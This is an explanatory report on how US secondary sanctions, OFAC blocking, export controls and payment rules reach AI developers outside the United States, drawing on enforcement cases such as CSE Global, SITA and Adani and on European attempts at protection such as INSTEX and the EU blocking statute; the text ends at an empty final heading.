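# US secondary sanctions and AI developers based outside the United States

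## How US sanctions reach companies outside the United States

Economic sanctions are penalties that a government places on foreign states, companies or people, usually to change their conduct or to deny them money and technology. The United States can use them against companies that have no office there. The Atlantic Council (2019), a Washington think tank, attributed this to the power of the dollar, the size of the American market and the dominance of the American financial system. AI developers are also vulnerable because American companies design most of the chips used to train large models. This applies both to frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, and to smaller developers.

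The risk to an AI lab in Paris, Abu Dhabi or Beijing depends on which power the US government would use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026), an overview for members of Congress, counts export controls, tariffs, investment limits, frozen property and visa bans all as sanctions, and the press uses the word in much the same way. These measures have very different effects: one may stop a lab from buying chips, while another may bar all Americans from doing business with it.

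### Four tools

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that apply to US persons and to transactions with a link to the United States. A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. In June 2024, the Treasury announced a ban on providing certain software and IT services to anyone in Russia. The National Law Review, a legal publication, reported that the ban would start that September. An American lab would break the ban by selling a covered service to an engineering firm in Moscow, but a Turkish lab could sell the same service from its own servers, for lira, without breaking it.

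The Turkish deal can fall under primary sanctions if it involves the United States, even though the lab is foreign. If the Treasury has already frozen the Moscow firm's property and the firm pays in dollars, the money will usually pass through an account at a US bank, and the lab will have caused that bank to break sanctions. Causing a violation is itself an offence under US law, and foreign technology firms have paid large penalties for it.

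Secondary sanctions expose foreigners to penalties for dealing with targets of US sanctions. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, writing about banks that serve Russia's arms industry, notes that this risk extends to business that breaks no US law and has no US connection. If a Turkish lab adapts a vision model for a blocked Russian drone maker, takes payment in lira and runs everything on its own machines, it may not have broken US law, but the Treasury could still freeze its property and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Congressional Research Service describes the aim as deterring third parties in order to cut the main target off from outside help.

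Congress added to these powers in 2026. The president signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act on 18 September, and the White House's *Implementing the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026) followed in October. According to *President signs Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Act requires the president to block certain foreigners who support Russia's defence industry. It also provides for sanctions on foreign banks that do significant business with named Russian banks. Much of the wording is mandatory, but the president can waive the penalties by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest, so a foreign lab can learn little from the Act about whether the penalties it describes will be imposed.

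The Atlantic Council found that many non-US companies change their behaviour to avoid the risk of secondary sanctions. Some even refuse lawful business, which is known as over-compliance. By contrast, a few governments have a blocking statute, a law that forbids their own firms to obey listed foreign sanctions (the term is unrelated to the blocking of property).

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a licence, for which countries and for which users. Nobody may send items covered by US export rules to the foreign parties on its Entity List without a licence. A lab on the list loses its lawful supply of controlled hardware and technology, but the listing does not itself stop it from holding dollars, employing Americans or selling subscriptions in California.

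The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A processor made in Taiwan can therefore need a US government licence before it goes to Malaysia.

One US export control on AI is a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule applies even when a Chinese-owned lab rents machines in a third country, and BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence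 Technology* (2026) gives closing that gap as the rule's purpose.

The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Two labs in Singapore could therefore face different rules for the same chip, depending on where they are headquartered.

Investment restrictions apply to American investors. For example, the Treasury's rules on outbound investment may prohibit a venture firm in California from investing in a Chinese lab. The lab breaks no rule by seeking the investment, and it can take the same sum from a fund in Riyadh. Investment restrictions are therefore the mildest of the four tools for a lab with other backers, but they are serious for a lab whose plans depend on American venture capital.

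### The emergency powers behind financial sanctions

Many US financial sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad and endangers the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it earlier by joint resolution.

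The requirement to declare a national emergency has not been much of an obstacle to imposing sanctions. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of these emergencies are still in effect, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

An emergency gives the president two powers, both described in the ruling in *Vassiliades v. Blinken*. The president may investigate, regulate or prohibit foreign-exchange dealings and certain bank payments and transfers of credit. The president may also void or forbid dealings in property that is subject to US jurisdiction and in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Appeal courts have held that this second power authorises blocking, which means freezing a party's property and forbidding US persons to deal with it. In sanctions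 law, property includes contracts as well as bank balances, so a foreign lab's agreement with an American cloud provider counts.

In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use the same Act to impose tariffs. Before the Supreme Court ruled on them, Smith and Toussaint (2026) warned in *Tariffs and sanctions* that a decision against the tariffs might also unsettle sanctions and outbound investment restrictions, depending on its wording. The Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three on 20 February 2026, but its reasoning did not affect the power to block property.

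The government had relied on two words in the Act, "regulate" and "importation". The majority answered that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress grants the two separately when it means to grant both. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the Act, which also include "block", "nullify" and "prohibit". The majority wrote that each describes something a president might do in "sanctioning foreign actors" or in controlling Americans who trade abroad. As examples, it cited an order against diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and another banning transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. None of the nine verbs involves raising revenue, so tariffs did not belong with them.

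The argument against tariffs therefore depends partly on the Act being meant for sanctions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went further in a separate opinion, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) summarises. She concluded from the committee reports behind the Act that Congress had meant to delegate a power "to freeze and control foreign property transactions".

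Three of the six justices in the majority in the IEEPA tariff case invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of extraordinary economic or political weight, and they declined to exempt foreign affairs from it. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq argues that challengers can now raise the doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions too. That argument looks weak against an ordinary blocking order. Only three justices signed that part of the opinion, and they relied heavily on the fact that no president had ever used IEEPA for tariffs, whereas presidents have used it to freeze foreign property from the start. The argument would be stronger against a new kind of measure, such as barring Americans from using any foreign AI model.

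The ruling does not directly affect the Entity List, which does not depend on IEEPA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites as its legal basis the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress expressly authorised a list of foreign persons the government considers a threat.

### What blocking does to a company, and to the companies it owns

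The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers financial sanctions, usually blocks a company by adding it to the list of Specially Designated Nationals. US banks must then freeze any of the company's money that reaches them, and US persons generally may not do business with it.

The effects on an AI lab would come quickly. Its American cloud provider would have to stop serving it, app stores run by American companies would have to drop its products, and its American employees would have to stop working for it, wherever they lived. American shareholders would still own their shares but could not sell them or invest more. OFAC can license exceptions, for instance to let customers wind down their contracts. US primary sanctions would still allow a supplier in Seoul or Frankfurt to do business with the lab, provided the business had no US link, but the supplier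 would have to consider the risk of being sanctioned itself.

Blocking also spreads through ownership. According to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, an entity counts as blocked under OFAC's 50 percent rule if one or more blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, even if the entity itself is not on any list. If one blocked investor holds 30 percent of a lab and another holds 25 percent, the lab is blocked because their combined stake is 55 percent, although neither investor controls it. The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a blocked person owns half of a holding company that owns half of a lab, the lab is blocked, although the blocked person's share of its profits would be only a quarter.

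Reducing the blocked owner's stake to 49 percent, the obvious way to avoid the sanctions, is less safe than it used to be. In March 2026, OFAC issued guidance telling companies to look past legal formalities to "practical and economic realities". Jenner & Block reads this as making 50 percent the minimum standard for ownership checks rather than the maximum. The law firm Davis Polk points to enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a trust in the United States, which OFAC treated as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, although that person held less than half. Davis Polk reasonably finds this in tension with the 50 percent rule. A lab with a sanctioned minority shareholder now has to consider who controls it as well as who owns its shares.

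Commerce has tried to give its own lists a similar reach. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it suspended the change that November and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not covered by the listing just because of who owns it, although a majority-owned subsidiary of a blocked company is still blocked automatically. Exporters must still consider the risk of goods passing between a listed company and its subsidiary.

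### How a foreign bank loses its dollars

Few foreign banks can clear dollars on their own. They usually do it through an account at a bank in the United States, called a correspondent account. If the American bank closes the account, the foreign bank has to find another way to send and receive dollars for all its customers.

For example, an executive order of December 2023 allowed OFAC to sanction foreign banks that help Russia's war economy. OFAC (2024) told banks that they risk sanctions if they conduct or facilitate a significant transaction, or provide any service, involving Russia's "military-industrial base". Since June 2024 that term has covered everyone blocked under the main Russia order. It also covers anyone who operates in the Russian technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors, so a Russian software company with no military customers could be included.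 OFAC can block a bank altogether, or prohibit or restrict its US correspondent accounts. Payments for such things as food, medicine, energy and telecommunications are still allowed.

A payment can trigger sanctions even if it isn't in dollars. One of OFAC's examples of a high-risk bank is a small one that deals with blocked Russian banks to finance trade in the local currency. Such a bank could lose its dollar accounts.

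US sanctions can affect an AI lab through its bank. OFAC suggests that banks tell customers not to use their accounts for business with Russia's military-industrial base, and that they ask high-risk customers to attest that they do no such business. It also suggests that banks consider restricting the account of a customer that does not answer questions about worrying activity, or ending the relationship. A Turkish lab with one software client in Moscow could lose its bank in this way even if OFAC had never heard of it, because access to the dollar is worth far more to the bank than one customer's fees.

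### Where a foreign lab is exposed

A lab outside the United States can depend on American people, companies or technology in six main ways.

| Route of exposure | The American link | What the lab could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar payments | Foreign banks usually settle dollars through US correspondent accounts | The ability to pay and collect in dollars; it may also owe penalties for causing a violation |
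| US-person staff and directors | Sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live | Their help with a forbidden deal, or all their work if OFAC blocks the lab |
| US investors | Investment restrictions and blocking both bind American funds and shareholders | New capital, and existing investors' freedom to sell |
| US customers and app stores | Apple and Google, which run the main phone app stores, are US persons | Sales in the United States, and distribution by phone almost everywhere |
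| US cloud services | The provider is a US person, and its advanced chips fall under export controls | Computing power for training models and for serving users |
| Chips made with US technology | The foreign direct product rule covers many chips made outside the United States | New hardware, and sometimes rented hardware in third countries |

Some of an AI lab's links to the United States are easier to give up than others. A lab can switch to invoicing in euros within a month and keep an American director out of a sensitive vote. Replacing its American investors takes longer. Dependence on American technology for advanced chips is the hardest to end, because using a non-American supplier does not help if the supplier's factory runs on American equipment.

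Some labs loosen one of these ties by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can run after downloading their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If OFAC blocked the developer of such a model, the developer's accounts would freeze and its American contracts would stop, but copies that others had already downloaded would still work.

In January 2025, a US rule created an export control on certain AI model weights. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that a November 2026 rule removed the control.

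### Two ways to become a target

A lab that is not the original target of sanctions can still be penalized for dealing with a blocked party, for example by selling to a blocked arms maker or buying computing power from a blocked supplier. The lab faces either secondary sanctions or, if the deal had a US link, a penalty for breaking primary ones. This risk is fairly manageable because the names of most blocked parties are public, and a lab can check its customers, suppliers and their owners before signing a deal. Checking names alone is not enough, because under the 50 percent rule a company can be blocked through its owners without being listed itself.

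An AI developer based outside the United States can also be sanctioned for its own conduct, even if it has no sanctioned customers. The Congressional Research Service lists malicious cyber activity, interference in US elections and human rights violations among the grounds for sanctions, and an AI company could conceivably be accused of any of them. Theft of trade secrets is another ground. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies and investment entities that it connected to stolen Google AI technology, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). When OFAC blocks a company for its own conduct, this is direct blocking rather than a secondary sanction, though headlines rarely distinguish the two.

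Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, is the hardest conduct to classify. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over labs that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use. It is debatable whether this amounts to stealing a trade secret, since the competitor sells those same outputs to any paying customer.

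Export controls can apply to a lab that has done neither of these things. The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power a company headquartered in China can rent abroad, regardless of its conduct or customers.

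## Foreign technology firms penalised over dollar payments and US servers

Two foreign technology companies, CSE Global of Singapore and SITA of Switzerland, have paid OFAC millions of dollars over work that benefited Iranian projects or airlines blocked under US sanctions. OFAC accused both of breaking primary sanctions, not secondary ones, because CSE's subsidiary paid its suppliers in dollars and SITA used American servers and software.

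### CSE Global and the offence of causing a violation

In 2010 and 2011 CSE TransTel, a subsidiary of CSE Global, agreed to deliver and install telecommunications equipment for several energy projects in Iran and its waters. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017), CSE TransTel hired other companies for the work, some of them Iranian, and paid them from a dollar account at a bank in Singapore.

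In April 2012 senior executives of both CSE companies signed a letter to that bank promising not to route any Iran-related transactions through it, in exchange for continued banking services. TransTel broke the promise within two months. Between June 2012 and March 2013 it sent 104 dollar transfers worth $11,111,812 to suppliers on the Iranian projects. All passed through the United States, and TransTel did not mention Iran, the projects or any Iranian party in any of them.

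US rules bar American banks from exporting financial services to Iran, and IEEPA makes it illegal to cause a violation as well as to commit one. OFAC concluded that TransTel had caused at least six financial institutions to export services to Iran by processing the transfers. The only American link was the use of dollars. Export Law Blog pointed out that OFAC did not allege that the equipment or the suppliers' services came from the United States.

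TransTel agreed to pay $12,027,066, more than it had transferred but less than a third of the $38,181,161 maximum penalty. OFAC classed the case as egregious because managers acted knowingly and had misled their bank. OFAC gave credit for cooperation, later improvements in compliance and a clean record over the previous five years.

In earlier cases on similar facts, OFAC had pursued the foreign bank. The law firm Akin Gump's *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction of U.S. Sanctions* describes this as the first penalty on a non-financial foreign company whose only link to the United States was payment in dollars. OFAC's claim is open to dispute, since TransTel instructed a bank in Singapore and American banks supplied the service that broke the rules. But the false promise and the missing names kept those banks from stopping the payments, which weakened TransTel's position. TransTel settled,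 so no court ruled on OFAC's theory.

OFAC has since applied the same reasoning to sellers, in a $4.38 million settlement with a multinational company. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the settlement in *$4.38 Million Penalty for Sanctions Violations*.

### A $2 million invoice in dollars and in euros

Suppose a lab in Paris sells a year's access to its model for $2 million to an engineering firm in Dubai. The lab knows that the firm will use the model to run a petrochemical plant in Iran. It serves the model from its own machines in France, and no American works on the contract. If the lab bills in dollars, a typical payment goes as follows:

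1. The engineering firm tells its bank in Dubai to pay $2 million to the lab's account at a bank in Paris. The Dubai bank deducts the money from the firm's account.
2. The Dubai bank keeps its own dollars in a correspondent account at a bank in New York. It instructs that bank to pay the Paris bank.
3. The New York bank checks the names in the instruction against OFAC's list. If it finds no match, it deducts $2 million from the Dubai bank's account.
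4. The Paris bank has its correspondent account at another New York bank, so the first New York bank sends the money there through an American payment system.
5. The second New York bank makes its own checks and adds $2 million to the Paris bank's account.
6. The Paris bank adds $2 million to the lab's account.

The dollars have stayed in New York, and only the banks' records of who owns them have changed. If the Dubai and Paris banks used the same New York bank, that bank would move the money between their accounts, but the transfer would still take place in the United States.

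If the payment instruction mentions the Iranian plant, the first New York bank can be expected to stop the payment. If nobody mentions the plant, two American banks unwittingly provide a service to Iran, and OFAC can accuse the lab of causing them to do so.

The lab usually has little control over which banks handle its payment. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), from a website that follows OFAC's cases, describes how Bank of America began using software in 2021 to pick intermediary banks from an outside company's directory. In March 2022 the bank learned that the directory included Russian banks that OFAC had blocked. This was one of four problems behind the settlement, which covered 475 apparent violations. Such penalties give American banks a reason to question foreign payments closely, including lawful ones.

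If the lab bills the same amount in euros, the Dubai bank pays from its euro account at a Frankfurt bank, which sends the money to the Paris bank through a European payment system. No American bank takes part, so the lab has not caused one to break sanctions. The lab could still cause a violation if the Frankfurt bank were a branch of an American bank, because foreign branches count as US persons, or if the engineering firm had to sell dollars to get the euros, since that exchange would probably clear in New York.

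A recent case supports this reading. OFAC (2026) announced in May that Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, would pay $275 million over liquefied petroleum gas it had bought from a trader in Dubai. The trader had passed off Iranian gas as Omani and Iraqi. Adani bought 35 cargoes, but OFAC counted only 32 violations, one for each shipment that involved payments through American financial institutions. Adani either never completed payment for the other three or paid entirely in Emirati dirhams.

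The Adani case also shows that a company can be liable without lying to its bank. The shipping documents did not identify the gas as Iranian, and Adani had checked the sellers and ships against OFAC's list. OFAC found that Adani had still acted recklessly, because the gas was suspiciously cheap, the ships behaved oddly and outsiders had warned of an Iranian source. The payments came to about $192 million, and the settlement was OFAC's largest since 2023, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026). An AI lab that sells through a reseller could face a similar accusation if it ignored signs that the real user was in Iran.

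### SITA and its American servers

Billing in a currency other than the dollar would not have protected SITA, a Geneva-based company that provides communications and software to airlines. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for February 26, 2020* (2020) covers SITA services that benefited five airlines OFAC had blocked under its terrorism sanctions. Three of them, Mahan Air, Syrian Arab Airlines and Caspian Air, were members and part-owners of SITA.

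OFAC counted 9,256 apparent violations between April 2013 and February 2018, worth about $2.43 million in total. It based its case on where the services came from and made no claim about the currency of payment. Each of the three services has a rough equivalent at an AI lab.

| SITA's service | Link to the United States | Similar arrangement at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Type B messaging, which airlines use for tasks such as ordering fuel and maintenance | The messages passed through a switch in Atlanta | Users' requests pass through an American data centre |
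| Maestro, which handles check-in and baggage | The software was of US origin | The lab's product contains American software |
| WorldTracer, which finds lost bags | It ran on servers in the United States, and an American subsidiary maintained it | The model runs on American servers, or American staff maintain it |

SITA had message switches in Atlanta and Singapore, and every messaging violation that OFAC counted involved the Atlanta switch. A foreign lab could therefore reduce its exposure by keeping some customers' requests off American servers, but it would have to control the routing closely. If its system sent overflow traffic from Paris to Virginia on busy days, those requests would have the same kind of US link as SITA's Atlanta messages. Renting a Frankfurt data centre from an American cloud company might not remove the US link, because the provider may be a US person.

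The software claim is harder to plan for because OFAC did not state how much of a product must be American for the claim to apply. OFAC treated Maestro as subject to US jurisdiction because it was of US origin and SITA knew that blocked airlines would benefit from it. A lab that licensed an American company's software and built it into a product for a blocked customer would be close to SITA's position. The case for US jurisdiction would be much weaker if the product were a model trained with a freely available American programming library.

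SITA had made some effort to comply. After OFAC blocked Mahan, for example, SITA reviewed its contracts and ended the airline's ticketing, airfare and e-commerce services, but kept providing the three in the table. OFAC judged the case non-egregious, and SITA agreed to pay $7,829,640, a little over three times the value of the transactions.

The legal maximum penalty for SITA was $2,453,077,327 because the law caps the penalty for each violation at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. SITA's violations were worth about $262 each on average, but the maximum penalty for each was roughly $265,000. An AI lab that charges by the request can also make thousands of small sales to one customer. If OFAC counted each sale as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum could be very large, although SITA's actual penalty was only about 0.3 per cent of the maximum.

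In *OFAC $7.8M Settlement With Swiss Company Expands Tech Enforcement*, Eric Sandberg-Zakian, a partner at the law firm Covington, called the settlement a reminder that foreign companies also face enforcement risk. No comparable settlement with a foreign software or cloud company appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The closest is with the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift AG, which DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) discusses. ShapeShift was incorporated in Switzerland but had its headquarters in Colorado, so its settlement is a poor guide to how OFAC would treat a lab based entirely abroad.

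In October 2026 OFAC reached a $1,529,685 settlement with Extreme Networks, an American company that sells AI and cloud networking products. The company had exported equipment and services to a firm majority-owned by a blocked Russian arms maker, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026).

OFAC brings few public cases of any kind. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide, counts 14 settlements or penalties in 2025 and five in the part of 2026 it covers. The chance that OFAC will penalise any one foreign lab is therefore small, but the lab's bank has to apply the rules to every payment.

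### The threat to foreign banks

CSE and SITA each had a US link that let OFAC claim a breach of American law. Biden's Executive Order 14114, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (December 2023), covers foreign banks that help Russia's war economy and requires no such link. The law firm Debevoise wrote in *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) that the order targets conduct wholly outside the United States.

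Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the order covers banks that deal with Russia's military-industrial base "knowingly or unknowingly". The Treasury also does not have to warn a bank before sanctioning it.

The order's definition of a foreign financial institution covers credit card operators, money transfer businesses, insurers and investment companies as well as banks. A foreign AI lab does not meet the definition merely by selling software, but it may depend on several businesses that meet it. Its card processor, its insurer or a foreign investment fund that owns part of it could cut ties with the lab to protect their own access to the United States.

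Banks seem to have responded to the threat, though the evidence is uneven. Koning (2024), a blogger who writes about money, reported that Turkish exports to Russia fell in the months after the order, but described the early evidence as anecdotal. Exports can also fall for other reasons. The economist Elina Ribakova told a US congressional commission that the threat had significantly hindered payments and even trade between China and Russia (*Elina Ribakova Testimony*, 2025). She also described trade between the two countries as booming, which suggests the order made payments harder without stopping trade as a whole.

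Bankingnews' *Αμερικανικό μπλόκο στο γιουάν* (2026), a report on a Greek financial news site, gives more recent figures. It reported that the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22 per cent in November 2026 and that transactions had halved. It attributed this to the largest Chinese banks cutting back their business with Russian companies for fear of US secondary sanctions. The rouble had become the main currency in Russia's trade with Asia. Bankingnews is a weak source for numbers this precise, but its account of the banks' behaviour agrees with Ribakova's.

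The Chinese banks' caution matters for AI developers because much of the business the banks gave up was in yuan. Those payments did not pass through New York, but the banks could still have lost their dollar accounts for handling them. European companies left Iran for much the same reason (KSE, 2025).

How seriously banks take the threat depends on whether they expect Washington to act on it. President Trump renewed the emergency behind the 2023 order for another year in a notice published in March (Federal Register, 2026). But in October he waived much of September's new Russia sanctions law, including its sanctions on top Russian banks, according to MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement*. There is similar doubt about Operation Economic Outcast, the administration's 2026 campaign to isolate Iran. In *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, by Alex Raufoglu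 of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, experts said the campaign could work only if Washington acted on its threats.

### How much another currency would help an AI developer

Billing in euros, yuan or dirhams protects a foreign lab from the accusation that OFAC made against CSE, provided the whole payment stays outside the American financial system. This helps a lab with customers in sanctioned countries, but does little for one that sells only to hospitals in Spain, because dollar payments from those hospitals break no sanctions.

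The lab's American employees are still bound by primary sanctions after the change of currency. In September 2026 a US permanent resident agreed to pay $1,427,230 over dealings that included advising the managers of a leading Iranian software company, according to Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Update, Part 3* (2026). Living abroad does not exempt them either, a lesson that Hogan Lovells' *OFAC settles $3.7 million enforcement action for apparent violations of Syria sanctions* draws from a February 2026 case in which a US person had managed Syrian real estate companies. If an American engineer at the Paris lab adapted the model for the Iranian plant, the engineer would risk a penalty however the customer paid, and the lab could be accused of causing the violation.

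A lab that used American servers or software would also still have SITA's problem. A lab with an American parent would have further obligations under the Iran sanctions. Even a lab with no American links could face secondary sanctions. The analyst Irene Kenyon makes this point about foreign businesses generally in *Secondary Sanctions*.

An AI developer that wants to avoid dollar payments would also have to persuade its customers and banks to use another currency. *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves* (2026) found that US sanctions were associated with a higher share of Chinese currency in central bank reserves. But more trade with China was associated with a higher share of dollars, possibly because the dollar is still used to price and settle trade, including trade that involves China. Central bank reserves are a poor guide to what an AI lab's customers will accept,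 but these findings give little reason to expect the dollar to disappear from business contracts soon.

A lab that wanted to keep serving a sanctioned customer would need a bank willing to accept the payments. The large banks that are most useful to an international company also tend to have the most dollar business to lose. A small local bank with no American accounts might agree, but it would be little help in paying an American cloud provider or receiving money from investors in New York. The lab could use the small bank for the sanctioned customer and a large one for everything else, but the large bank might still drop the lab if it found out.

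## When US sanctions hit Europe: the Iran trade and the International Criminal Court

A lab that loses a bank or a supplier to American pressure may ask its own government for help. European governments have twice tried to protect lawful business from US sanctions in recent years. The first attempt concerned trade with Iran, after secondary sanctions returned in 2018. The second concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The United States imposed blocking sanctions first on the court's judges and prosecutors and, since October 2026, on the court itself.

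### How European companies left Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the United States stopped applying most of its secondary sanctions on Iran, and European companies resumed business there. On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. Companies had 90 or 180 days to wind down, depending on their business, and the last sanctions returned on 5 November. European governments still supported the agreement, and trade with Iran remained legal in Europe.

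Most of the large companies announced their departure well before the deadlines.

| Company | Business in Iran | Response in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, French oil company | Majority stake in a project on the South Pars gas field | Said in May that it would leave unless it got a US waiver, and was out by August |
| PSA, French maker of Peugeot cars | Joint ventures that sold about 445,000 cars in 2017 | Began suspending the ventures in June |
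| Maersk, Danish shipping group | Cargo to and from Iran | Said in May that it would wind down |
| CMA CGM, French shipping line | Container services | Announced its withdrawal in July |
| Daimler, German vehicle maker | Plans to build trucks with local partners | Dropped the plans in August |
| SWIFT, Belgian bank messaging network | Messages for Iranian banks | Cut off some of the banks in November |

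Total explained its reasons for leaving in unusual detail. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, and American shareholders held over 30 per cent of its shares. It had more than $10 billion invested in the United States but had spent less than €40 million on the gas project. Given those numbers, no European law could have made staying a sensible choice. An AI lab with American investors and an American cloud provider would face a similar choice if the US government objected to one of its customers.

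Airbus lost its Iranian business through a US licensing requirement rather than secondary sanctions. Iran Air had ordered 100 of its aircraft, but they contained enough American parts to need a US licence, which the Treasury revoked after Airbus had delivered three. Airbus's reliance on those parts is a closer parallel to an AI lab's dependence on American chip technology. No promise of protection from the French or German government could have replaced the parts.

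Even the EU's own bank, the European Investment Bank, stayed out of Iran. The European Commission, the EU's executive, made the bank eligible to lend there, but the bank's president said in July 2018 that doing so would endanger its business, which depends on raising money from international investors.

### INSTEX

France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a payment channel called INSTEX in January 2019 so that companies could trade with Iran without sending money there. Suppose a German company sells €500,000 of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian importer buys €500,000 of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Through INSTEX, the Italian importer would pay the German company, and an Iranian counterpart body would arrange for the hospital to pay the grower. Both sellers would get their money without any payment crossing Iran's border or using dollars.

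The scheme had a weakness largely unrelated to American threats. It could pay European exporters only as much as European importers owed Iran, and Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil. EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019. INSTEX also began with food and medicine, which US sanctions already exempted, so it never showed whether companies would use it for trade that Washington wanted to stop.

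INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Several other European countries had joined by then. In March 2023, its owners decided to close it and blamed Iran for obstructing INSTEX.

Total trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Much of the lost trade was in oil, cars and other goods that the sanctions targeted, so the fall does not measure over-compliance. Trade in exempt goods is better evidence. In *Maximum Pressure* (2019), Human Rights Watch found that companies and banks were refusing to supply or finance medical goods for Iran that US law allowed. The best-known case is Mölnlycke, a Swedish company whose dressings treat a rare and painful skin disease. It told an Iranian patients' charity that it had stopped doing business with Iran because of the sanctions, despite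 the exemption.

Companies may lose very little by leaving a sanctioned market. Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch (2021), in *Cheap Talk?*, studied how German non-financial companies responded to financial sanctions on a range of countries between 1999 and 2014. The companies did less business with the sanctioned countries but more with others, and the economists found no effect on the companies' total sales or employment. If that also holds for secondary sanctions, a government that wants its companies to stay has to offer a large reward or threaten a large penalty.

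### The EU blocking statute

The EU already had a law meant to supply the penalty, the blocking statute it adopted in 1996 against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Al-Haq's legal brief *Defending Justice* (2025) lists the statute's later amendments, the last of which extended it in June 2018 to the returning Iran sanctions. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, has an interest in the matter because the United States later sanctioned it under the same order as the ICC judges.

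| Provision | What it says |
|---|---|
| Annex | Lists the foreign laws that the statute counters, all of them US measures on Cuba or Iran |
| Article 2 | A company whose interests a listed law affects must tell the Commission within 30 days |
| Article 4 | Nobody in the EU may recognise or enforce a foreign judgment or official decision that applies a listed law |
| Article 5, first paragraph | EU companies and residents must not comply with a listed law, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act |
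| Article 5, second paragraph | The Commission may let a company comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's |
| Article 6 | A company may recover its losses from whoever caused them by applying a listed law, if necessary by having a court seize assets in the EU |
| Article 9 | Each member state sets its own penalties |
| Article 11 | The statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, and EU nationals who live there, among others |

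For an AI lab, the most important part of the statute is the annex, which lists the US measures it covers. If the United States blocked a French lab under a new executive order, the statute would not protect the lab until the Commission added that order to the annex. Until then, European banks and customers could drop the lab without breaking EU law.

Under Article 11, the EU blocking statute binds the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company because the subsidiary is an EU company. According to the Commission's 2018 guidance, the statute does not bind a branch of the American company. The subsidiary could face both an EU order to keep serving a customer and a US order, passed down by its parent, to stop.

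Article 6 is weaker than it looks because a claimant needs somebody to sue. The US government would plead immunity, which leaves business partners, such as a bank that closed the claimant's account. Penalties under Article 9 are modest. Germany's maximum is €500,000, while a company like Total had billions at stake in the United States.

The Commission has also used its power to grant exceptions to the ban on complying with US sanctions. It allowed Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for investors, to comply when handling shares that belonged to IFIC Holding, a German company indirectly owned by the Iranian state. This let Clearstream lawfully withhold services from IFIC. IFIC challenged the decision and lost in the EU's General Court in July 2023.

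### Bank Melli and the unexplained cancellation

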